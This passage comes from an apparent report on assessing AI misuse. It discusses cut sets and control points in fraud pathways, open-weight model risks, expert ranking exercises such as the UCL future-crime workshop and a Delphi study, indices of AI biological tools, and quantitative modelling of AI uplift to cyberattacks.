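A *cut set* is a group of steps whose removal breaks every route. The bank transfer is a cut set by itself. The two models form another, and so do telephone and email. The hosted model and the telephone are not a cut set, because blocking them closes only three of the four routes. A defender normally wants a *minimal* cut set, one in which every step is necessary. The bank transfer and the hosted model form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because blocking the transfer alone breaks every route.

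Controls rarely block a step completely, so it helps to estimate what each step would cost the attacker. Say the hosted model costs the fraudster $100 in money and effort, the open-weight model $400, telephone calls $200, emails $50, and an account to receive the money $1,000. By Schneier's rules, the cheapest attack uses the hosted model, emails and the account, and costs 100 + 50 + 1,000 = $1,150. If the fraudster couldn't use the hosted model, the cheapest attack would cost $1,450. If only email were unavailable, it would cost $1,300. If banks instead raised the cost of a usable account to $3,000, it would cost $3,150. A fraudster who expects to make $2,000 from each attempt would give up only in the last case.

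A cut set blocks only the routes that are on the map. The fraudster could write the email without any AI, and if the map had included that route, blocking both models would not have been a cut set. If the clerk could pay in gift cards or cryptocurrency, stopping the transfer wouldn't be enough either. Once a workshop has found a cut set, the facilitator should therefore ask the practitioners to look for ways around it.

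The level of detail also matters. "Bank transfer" is one step on the map, but the fraudster may have dozens of accounts to choose from, so closing one achieves little. The company's own bank can do more by delaying any large payment to a new recipient.

### Choosing a control point

Counting the routes that cross a step is a good start in choosing where to interrupt a pathway, but an attacker may find a substitute for that step. A study of spam shows one way to check. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues (2011) collected spam for three months, traced the websites behind it and made more than 100 purchases to see where the money went. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. Until then, much of the effort against spam had gone into filters and web servers. Stefan Savage, one of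 the researchers, told Scientific American in *Secret to Stopping Spam* that a spam business will carry on if defenders spend their money on technical fixes that have little effect on its income.

The banks were a promising control point because spammers couldn't easily replace them. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) notes that changing banks was costly and that spammers rarely did it. But it also warns that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and much spam didn't sell anything directly. An impersonation fraudster would probably find it easier to switch banks, because receiving a transfer takes only an ordinary account, not a bank willing to process card sales.

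Someone also needs the authority to act. The three banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, out of reach of most countries where people received the spam. According to Discover's *How to Stop Spammers*, the researchers suggested acting at the customer's end instead: Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts, much as existing restrictions already blocked some payments for online gambling. The article also raises the question of civil liberties. A workshop without anyone from a bank or card network could easily recommend such a control without knowing whether anyone can operate it.

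Controls can also burden legitimate users. A bank that delays every payment to a new recipient will stop some frauds, but it will also annoy many customers making legitimate purchases, such as a car. Controls can even help attackers. Cornish mentions subway posters that warned passengers about pickpockets. Thieves watched where passengers checked for their wallets after reading the posters.

The table applies these tests to three controls. In the third, DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order for laboratories check whether an order resembles dangerous genetic material and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

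| Test | Model access | Payments | DNA-synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes that cross it | Only those that use the restricted model | Most frauds, but few attacks whose aim is not money | Those that need made-to-order DNA |
| Possible substitutes | Another model, or none | Other accounts or means of payment | Suppliers that don't screen, or in-house production |
| Who has authority | The developer, while it runs the model | Banks, card networks and regulators | Suppliers, and governments that regulate them |
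| Cost to legitimate users | Refused questions, identity checks | Delayed or wrongly blocked payments | Delays and questions for some researchers |

Payment checks and DNA screening work regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used, so for many pathways they are better places to start than the model. They also don't restrict the model's other users. However, each covers only one kind of misuse, whereas a developer that bans a malicious user can interrupt fraud, hacking and laboratory planning at the same time.

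Anderljung and Hazell think the case for restricting what models can do gets stronger as the possible harm grows, as the misuse becomes harder to stop at later steps, and as restrictions become better targeted. By this reasoning, a developer should worry more about a model helping with a biological weapon than with a fraudulent invoice, because a bank can often stop or trace a payment, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released. They also call for estimates of how much legitimate use each restriction would prevent, which is the vaguest row of the table.

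One way to reduce that drawback is to restrict only the dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes limiting these capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses. A security company could then use a model to look for flaws in its clients' software, while the general public could not. The paper also recommends using AI to strengthen society's defences, so that severe harm remains difficult to cause even with a capable model.

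Organisers can use more than one control. If two controls each miss half of all attempts and fail independently, only a quarter of attempts get past both. But a fraudster who has taken over the finance director's email account may defeat both the spam filter and an emailed request for confirmation. A call to the director's known number would still work, for the same reason that the violet-teaming groups wanted staff to telephone the laboratory.

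### What open weights change

In the fraud example, the two models together are a cut set only if somebody can block both. A developer can close an account, change a safeguard or look through its records after a crime when it hosts the model, but it can do none of this for an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can also cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A licence may forbid misuse, but it is hard to enforce against someone the developer can't identify.

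In the fraud test, the uncensored Llama model was one of the least powerful of the fourteen models, yet it gave the most usable answers because it seldom refused. Restricting the best hosted models may therefore make very little difference to misuse that needs only modest ability, such as writing a persuasive message. Such restrictions matter more when the misuse needs an ability that no open-weight model has yet.

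That advantage is temporary. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and that the gap would shrink. A workshop that recommends restricting a hosted model should ask how defenders will use the extra months. In that time, banks could tighten their checks on new recipients, and DNA suppliers that don't yet screen orders could start.

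The most important control point for an open-weight model comes before its release, while the developer can still test it, delay it or keep the weights private. Özcan and her co-authors want developers to release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They also expect open models to bring large benefits to research and business, though they acknowledge that there are few studies of the economic effects. A developer that keeps its weights private denies researchers and businesses those benefits, and gains little safety if a competitor releases a similar model the following month.

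## How are misuse threats ranked?

A police force with a list of twenty possible misuses can usually work on only a few of them. To choose, it has to compare threats that have little in common, such as a fraud that happens every day and an attack that may never happen. The organisers of a ranking exercise decide what the experts compare, how they record their judgements, and how to combine those judgements into one order. These choices can change which threat ranks first even if the experts' opinions stay the same.

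### The UCL workshop on future crime

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) held a two-day residential workshop called "AI & Future Crime". *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes how its 31 delegates ranked the ways criminals and terrorists might use AI. Fourteen delegates were academics, ten worked in the public sector and seven worked for private companies. The public-sector group included practitioners from the National Crime Agency, the Home Office and the College of Policing, whereas the 2017 Oxford meeting had lacked such practitioners. Most delegates were based in the UK, and three came from Poland.

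Before the workshop, the organisers collected examples of threats from research papers, the news and fiction. They presented these in four themed sessions, on prediction, fake content, surveillance and biometrics, and autonomous machines. After each briefing, groups of four to six people rated the organisers' examples and any other threats they thought of. They looked up to 15 years ahead, and a threat didn't have to be illegal already, because the law could change.

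Each group rated the crimes on four dimensions. *Harm* is the damage to victims or society. *Criminal profit* is how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, whether that is money, terror or ruining someone's reputation. *Achievability* is how feasible the crime is, given the technology and skills it needs. *Defeatability* is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable, so despite the name, a high score means the crime is difficult to defeat.

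The groups had to rate each dimension separately. When they rated harm, for example, they assumed the crime would succeed, so an implausible crime could still get the highest harm score.

### Sorting sixteen notes

The groups used a simplified form of *q-sorting*, in which people rank items by arranging them in a grid with few spaces at the extremes and many in the middle. The psychologist William Stephenson developed it to study people's opinions. At UCL, each group had one grid per dimension, with 16 squares in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note, put the more worrying ones further to the right, and moved the notes around as new crimes came up. The organisers later scored the columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right.

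The grid stops a group from calling everything severe, since only one crime fits in the last column and two in the column before it. It also avoids arguments about the middle of the list, where four crimes can share a column. Delegates told the organisers that the grid was helpful.

The scores are relative. Some crime has to go in the −3 column even if all sixteen would be terrible. If the organisers added several trivial crimes, the others would score higher without becoming more dangerous. The worst crime also scores only one point more than the two ranked just below it, whether it would do slightly more damage or a thousand times more.

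Caldwell and his co-authors then merged crimes they considered similar, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged the scores across groups. They standardised each dimension to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

Some of the counts Caldwell and colleagues published are inconsistent. They give the number of final categories as 18 but describe 20, and they mention six groups in the text but five in the caption to the ranking chart. The workshop itself more likely had six, because five groups of at most six people would have left out one of the 31 delegates. The chart may omit one group's grids. With so few groups, one group with unusual opinions can noticeably change an average. Each grid had only 16 places, so no group can have compared all 18 crimes on a single grid.

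### Turning four scores into one

To get an overall ranking, the organisers combined the four standardised scores:

severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad the result would be. The severity score is the lower of the two sums. Two invented threats show the effect.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
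|---|---|---|
| Achievability | 1 | −1 |
| Defeatability | 1 | 0 |
| **Achievability + defeatability** | **2** | **−1** |
| Harm | 1.5 | 3 |
| Profit | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Harm + profit** | **2** | **5** |
| All four added together | 4 | 4 |
| Severity by the UCL formula | 2 | −1 |

If the organisers had added the four scores, the two threats would have tied. Using the minimum puts A well ahead, because a threat then needs both a fair chance of success and a bad result to score highly. Crimes that are easy but trivial, or devastating but impractical, rank low. This is a reasonable method for a police force that wants to know which crimes it will probably have to deal with.

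Multiplying likelihood by impact is more common, but it wouldn't work with these scores. Their average is zero, so many are negative. A crime that scored −2 on both sums would get (−2) × (−2) = 4, the same as a crime that scored +2 on both. Taking the minimum of the two sums correctly gives the first crime −2 and the second +2.

The drawback is that the higher sum doesn't affect the result. If B's harm score rose from 3 to 30, its severity would still be −1. Suppose A is a common invoice fraud and B is an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. B would kill an average of 100 people a year, which is far worse than most frauds, but the formula would still put it near the bottom.

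B's low rank also depends on achievability, which a new AI model could change quickly. If a model raised B's achievability from −1 to 2, B's severity would also rise from −1 to 2, level with A. An organiser who uses this formula should therefore keep a separate list of threats that would be disastrous but currently seem too difficult, and check them again when more capable models appear.

Grouping profit with harm is also debatable. Criminals are more likely to attempt a profitable crime, so profit could just as well count towards likelihood. A would then score min(2.5, 1.5) = 1.5 and B min(1, 3) = 1, which would reduce A's lead from 3 to 0.5. For a terrorist, harm is the aim, so the original formula can count the same damage as both profit and harm.

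Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't know how to weight the dimensions and call the result only "broadly indicative". To avoid false precision, they grouped the crimes into eight levels and treated crimes within a level as equally worrying.

### The six highest-ranked crimes

The table summarises how the delegates rated the six crimes of greatest concern.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
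|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but its lowest score | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Just above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-written fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

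Impersonation ranked first overall, and banks now have to deal with voice-cloning fraud. Delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money. They thought the only effective defence might be for people to stop trusting what they see and hear. That would also do harm, because it would make genuine evidence easier to dismiss as fake.

Blackmail reached the top six despite average harm and fairly low achievability. Its high scores for profit and difficulty of defeat made up for those weaker scores, because the formula adds scores in pairs before taking the minimum.

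The ranking also depends on how people weigh the number of victims against the severity of the harm. Delegates were generally more worried about lesser harms to many people than about severe harm to a few. They gave AI-assisted stalking a low harm score because each case affects one person, although the organisers accept that it can be extremely damaging. A charity that supports victims of domestic abuse might reasonably give more weight to severity.

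News probably influenced the delegates too. During the workshop, the media reported that the creators of an AI text generator considered it too dangerous to release, which supported the view that fake news would be easy to produce. Caldwell and his co-authors think some concerns, such as election interference, may prove temporary or parochial. They also admit that the crimes varied widely in breadth. "Disrupting AI-controlled systems" covers everything from power cuts to failures in food distribution, whereas "burglar bots" are small robots that enter a house through the letterbox or cat flap.

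The highest-ranked threats aren't necessarily the best ones to spend money on. The organisers suggest looking for crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. Attacks using driverless vehicles are a good example, since the barriers and traffic restrictions that stop ordinary vehicle attacks should work against them too.

### Faults of risk matrices

Many organisations rank threats with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each threat goes into one box, and the colour of the box shows the threat's priority. The British government's National Risk Register uses a matrix with five levels on each side.

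In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that this method can put threats in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix counts probabilities above 50% and losses above $500,000 as high. A fraud with a 70% chance of costing $50,000 has high likelihood and low impact, so it gets a medium rating. A second fraud, with a 40% chance of costing $350,000, is low on both and gets a low rating. But the second fraud's expected loss (probability multiplied by loss) is $140,000, four times the first fraud's $35,000.

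One box can also contain very different threats. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10, but it goes in the same box as the $140,000 fraud. Cox found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

He also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more likely threats are the less harmful ones. Misuse often follows this pattern. Phishing is common and each attack usually does limited damage, while the most destructive attacks are rare. Adding levels to the matrix reduces the problem, but experts may not be able to make such fine distinctions.

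Cox also objects that the colours don't show how much it would cost to reduce a threat. A company might spend $50 million to make a red threat slightly less likely when a $10,000 change in how staff confirm payments would remove an amber one. The UCL organisers partly address this by plotting harm against how difficult each threat is to defeat, though this doesn't measure cost directly.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

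In a much larger exercise, experts were asked for percentages instead of places on a grid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts in 37 countries. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, of which three are deliberate misuse: fraud and manipulation, disinformation and surveillance, and weapons and cyberattacks. The others range from discrimination to environmental damage. For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The survey defined these levels for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, and the table shows two of them.

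| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

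These definitions help because experts might otherwise mean different things by "severe". But a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. The researchers created this gap after a pilot with six experts, when they raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Participants answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so participants may have imagined quite different measures from one another.

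For weapons and cyberattacks, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.0% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. Their average severity, 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between developers. All participants chose up to three risks that worried them most, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

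The average severity can hide a rare catastrophe, much as the UCL formula can. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (3) has the same average as one with equal chances of negligible harm (1) and catastrophe (5). In the actual results, false information ranked fifth on average severity, at 3.44, but its average probability of catastrophe was only 12.8%, well below the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. Someone mainly concerned with preventing catastrophes should therefore use the probability of catastrophe, not the average severity.

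### What the 21% means

Nobody can check the 21% the way they can check a weather forecast. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about a fifth of the days with that forecast, but there is no series of similar five-year periods in which AI-enabled attacks either did or didn't cause a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

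An average also doesn't show how much people disagreed. If three quarters of a panel answered 5% and the other quarter answered 69%, the average would be 21%, though nobody gave an answer close to that. The actual answers may not have split this way, but the researchers report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

The published 95% interval for the weapons and cyberattacks figure runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It shows roughly how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true probability has a 95% chance of being in that range, because a bigger panel would narrow the interval even if every member shared the same mistake.

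The sample was also smaller than the title suggests. People gave probabilities only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and 84 of the 272 did so for weapons and cyberattacks. Specialists know more about a subject, but they may also have chosen it because it worried them. Some participants had volunteered for the study, possibly for the same reason. The researchers note that in earlier forecasting studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did.

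Participants may not have been estimating the same event. One could have imagined a disease that killed more than a million people, and another could have imagined cyberattacks that cost $100 billion, both of which count as catastrophic. An expert who added up losses over five years might also reach the catastrophic level without expecting any single disaster, because a type of crime that already costs more than $10 billion a year would cost more than $50 billion over that period.

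Summaries can easily lose these qualifications. For example, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public web page, states in one place that 18 of the 24 risks "have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes". It adds that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. The paper cites guidelines for American dams as examples. But dam engineers have records of past failures, so the comparison makes the AI percentages look more solid than they are. The percentages still show which risks worried the panel most.

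### Why a category can't rank a pathway

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government that builds autonomous weapons and a lone criminal who writes malware with a chatbot. These threats have different attackers, steps and control points, so the 21% can't show which of them deserves more attention. Saeri and his co-authors acknowledge this, but say finer categories would have made an already long survey too demanding.

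A low-ranked category can also contain a very dangerous pathway. Suppose one category contains ten pathways, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and another contains one pathway with a 10% chance and nine with almost none. If the pathways are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18% for the first category and about 10% for the second. The first category ranks higher, although the second contains the most dangerous single pathway.

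The boundaries between categories also matter. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities". If the researchers had merged these two categories, or split cyberattacks from weapons, the order might have been different. The study also can't show whether an organisation should deal with invoice fraud before romance scams, because its fraud category includes both, along with cheating at university and making humiliating sexual images of people.

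The study also didn't cover which safeguards would work or what they would cost. Participants said that developers of general-purpose models and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with nearly all the risks, but their answers don't show where misuse could be controlled.

Smaller panels can focus on a narrower subject. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, consulted 13 experts on biological threats through interviews, two rounds of surveys and two workshops. With so few people, organisers can find out what each one means by an answer. But each person makes up almost 8% of the panel, so a few changes of mind can alter the result.

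### Ranking specific tools

Organisers can avoid some of the problems with broad categories by ranking named tools. The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this in 2025 with their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Unlike general-purpose models, these tools are built for specific tasks, such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will change.

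*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tool and identifies 1,131 tools. It assesses 57 of the most advanced in detail and gives each a composite score based on its capabilities that could be useful for misuse, its maturity, and its availability.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they needed a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools were open source, which means at least 8 of the 13. A Red rating therefore often comes too late for the developer to restrict access, as with open-weight models.

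An index of tools is easier to act on than a probability for a whole category. A government can ask specialists to examine a Red tool in depth, and researchers can score the same tool again after an update. Researchers can also base the ratings on published evidence of what a tool can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* recommends this kind of literature-based assessment as a first step for governments. Red teaming would often be too dangerous, since a full test might mean designing a new virus and measuring how harmful it is.

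But the index doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt. A tool can be Red even if no attacker wants it, or if attackers lack the laboratory skills to use its output. The violet-teaming groups concluded that their imaginary attackers had simpler options than an AI design tool, and scores for individual tools can't show that.

Scoring tools one at a time can also miss risks that come from combining them. Zakaria warns that the risk changes when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose model that can plan the work, or builds it into an agent that runs repeated designs automatically. Many more people might then be able to use a specialist tool that few could operate on its own.

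Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders can't fully check the ratings because the index doesn't name the finalist tools. A public list of the most dangerous tools would be an information hazard, but without one, developers can't dispute a rating and other researchers can't try to reproduce it. RAND plans to publish summaries of its future assessments and give trusted governments the details.

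A Red rating is most useful to a workshop as a starting point. Someone with access to the details could tell experts what the tool can do and describe an attacker, then ask which pathways would need that tool and what the attacker would use without it.

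## Can expert judgement be turned into estimates of harm?

A bank can use a ranking to decide which frauds deserve more attention, but the ranking won't show whether a fraud will cost it $1 million or $100 million a year. To estimate the loss, researchers split a misuse pathway into quantities that experts can estimate one at a time, then combine the estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated how AI would change the annual losses from each.

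### Four numbers multiplied together

All nine models use the same formula:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the third number is itself a product of the steps' probabilities. "Expected" means the average over many imaginary years, and any real year could be much better or worse.

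In an invented example, 100 criminals each try a three-step fraud ten times a year. AI then attracts some new criminals, speeds everyone up and makes the first two steps easier.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of each step | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | |
| Chance that all three succeed | 0.10 | 0.15 | × 1.5 |
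| Successful frauds | 100 | 270 | × 2.7 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | none |
| Annual harm | $5 million | $13.5 million | × 2.7 |

The number of attempts rises 1.8-fold, from 1,000 to 1,800, and the success rate rises 1.5-fold. Murray and his co-authors call the first increase *volume uplift* and the second *efficacy uplift*. Their product is the 2.7-fold rise in harm.

Banks need to handle more alerts if uplift increases the number of attempts, and they need a stronger check at some step if it makes the attempts better. If banks halve the chance that the third step succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.25, annual harm falls to $6.75 million. This is still more than the original $5 million because the number of attempts remains higher.

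Each change in the table is at most 1.5-fold, but together they nearly triple the harm. Errors multiply in the same way, so if experts overestimate each of the four numbers by a factor of two, the result is sixteen times too high.

### Choosing nine attacks

Nobody can model every cyberattack, so the researchers listed types of attacker, target and method and looked for combinations worth studying. They graded attackers by *operational capacity* (OC), a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report. Strictly speaking, the scale describes operations, but it is easy to apply to the people who carry them out.

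| Level | Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Phishing that redirects invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Extortion using stolen data; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | About ten people with up to $1 million | Overloading online services; ransomware against smaller companies; ransomware against large companies |
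| OC4 | A leading state-level cyber institution | Sabotage of a smaller power network; sabotage of a larger one |
| OC5 | A top-priority unit of a leading state | Stealing defence secrets |

A single scale is easier to use than Zhang's six attributes, but it combines skill, money and time, so a rich attacker with no technical skill doesn't fit any level well.

The researchers dropped unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs sabotaging a power network, and favoured attacks that were already common. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This was a sensible use of experts' time, but it means the nine scenarios are not a fair sample of cybercrime. Even if AI increases the harm in most of them, it may not do so in most cyberattacks.

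### From steps to a baseline

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It has 14 *tactics*, which are aims such as getting into a network or removing data from it, and many *techniques* for achieving each one. Murray's team considered using attack trees, but would have had to pick one network and ask experts for far more estimates than they could give. The team therefore asked mostly about whole tactics.

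A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. For example, keeping long-term access to a network is not a step in the ransomware models, because attackers can often finish before they need it.

Where a tactic has to be split into techniques, the researchers combine them by AND or OR, as in an attack tree, or by a third rule, CHOICE. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and another 50%:

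- **AND:** The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.
- **OR:** If the attacker tries both, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 80%.
- **CHOICE:** Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one. An attacker who picks at random has a 55% chance, and one who always picks the better technique has a 60% chance.

The OR rule can overstate the attacker's chance of success, since a well-defended company will probably stop both techniques. The steps don't have to be independent, because experts estimate the chance of each one assuming the attacker has reached it.

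The next step is to estimate the baseline risk, which is the harm when attackers make no significant use of AI. The researchers published their full calculation for ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. They assumed there are about 700 *affiliates*, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else, and that roughly 200 of these are groups of about ten people. They then estimated the shares that attack companies of this size, that both steal and encrypt data, and that get in through software flaws, which left about ten groups.

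For each group they assumed 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of nine steps, each at least 50% likely on its own. About four fifths of the damage is recovery costs, and the rest is ransom.

The baseline of 200 attempts is a compromise between three estimates. The researchers estimated 150 from the group's working hours, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang together. But the last two estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, and the finished model uses 6.4%. At that rate they rise to about 550 and 625, both above the 500 that the researchers treat as the high end. The baseline may therefore be too low, though the estimate from working hours doesn't depend on the success rate.

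The researchers also checked whether their result was plausible. If all affiliates earned as much per person as these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but the comparison tests only the ransom payments, not the much larger recovery costs.

### What does a test score say about a crime?

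To add AI to the risk model, experts have to judge how much an AI model with a given test score would help a real attacker. A pilot study shows how difficult this is. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a single step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates the malware.

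The experts were told that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They then saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles for testing AI models. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

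The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The organisers had divided the experts into two groups, and the second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that solving puzzles proves little, because real malware development is much less tidy.

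On the fourth task, the final answers in the first group were 55%, 60% and 60%. Both people who answered in the second group said 33%. Five answers are too few to tell which view is more common among experts. The split may have come partly from the discussion, since each group heard mainly its own argument.

Eleven people had accepted invitations, but some withdrew or left early, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. Participants wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some said seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had led them to raise their answer each time.

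Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and that researchers needed tests closer to real attacks or trials that measured uplift directly. The larger study in December still relied on puzzle scores, because a direct trial with OC5 attackers is hardly possible and no trial can measure a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Nine experts and the IDEA protocol

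The December study used Cybench and BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The study's organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on smaller companies.

Both studies followed the IDEA protocol (*investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate*). In the December version, the experts first studied the question and answered alone. They then met online to discuss their answers, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, facilitated the discussion. The experts then answered again in private, and the researchers combined the results. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement.

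For each question, an expert gives four answers. For example, they might say that a step's chance of success is at least 40%, at most 80% and most likely 65%, and that they are 90% sure the true value lies within that range. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

The ransomware model had ten factors to estimate, and the experts saw five tasks from each benchmark. Each expert therefore had to give 50 sets of answers with reasons, and then revise them. To keep the work manageable, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

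The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A step that succeeds 70% of the time can't improve by more than about 1.4-fold, but ten criminal groups could become twelve or 200. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the experts imagined more capable models.

In the discussion, the experts explained some of these disagreements using knowledge about ransomware that no benchmark could provide. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because technical skill isn't the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation. LockBit, for example, had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, freely available code, but critics replied that a victim has to recognise the gang's name to take its threat seriously. The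 experts also expected AI to save attackers a lot of technical work, but weren't sure that gangs would use the time for more attacks, since these might attract the police.

The ransomware study gives some support to Kemp and colleagues' doubts about how well experts judge their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert was wrong, since someone who disagrees with the group may know something the others don't, but it does mean that one expert's "90% sure" may be less reliable than another's. Some experts also made simple mistakes. One gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the baseline figure they had been given, apparently because they had overlooked it.

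In the final results every expert counts equally. The alternative is to give more weight to those who have been accurate before.

### Experts simulated by a language model

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine people had time to give. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the roles of five experts, including a network defender, a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. A human cybersecurity expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

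They tested the method on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the simulated experts with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the formula multiplies the quantities together, these gaps compound. If one panel estimates half as many attackers, half as many attempts and half as much damage as another, its total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

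The simulated experts also disagreed less and gave narrower ranges, especially for very capable AI. The same model played all five, so they shared its training and probably its mistakes, and their agreement is not a reliable sign of confidence. They sometimes estimated that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help attackers *less*, although they had been told that it could also solve all the easier tasks.

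The comparison shows that changing the panel can change the estimate tenfold, but not which panel was right, because nobody has measured the true uplift. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human panel, so there is no way to tell whether the simulated estimates for phishing or sabotage are low by a similar amount.

### From separate estimates to a total

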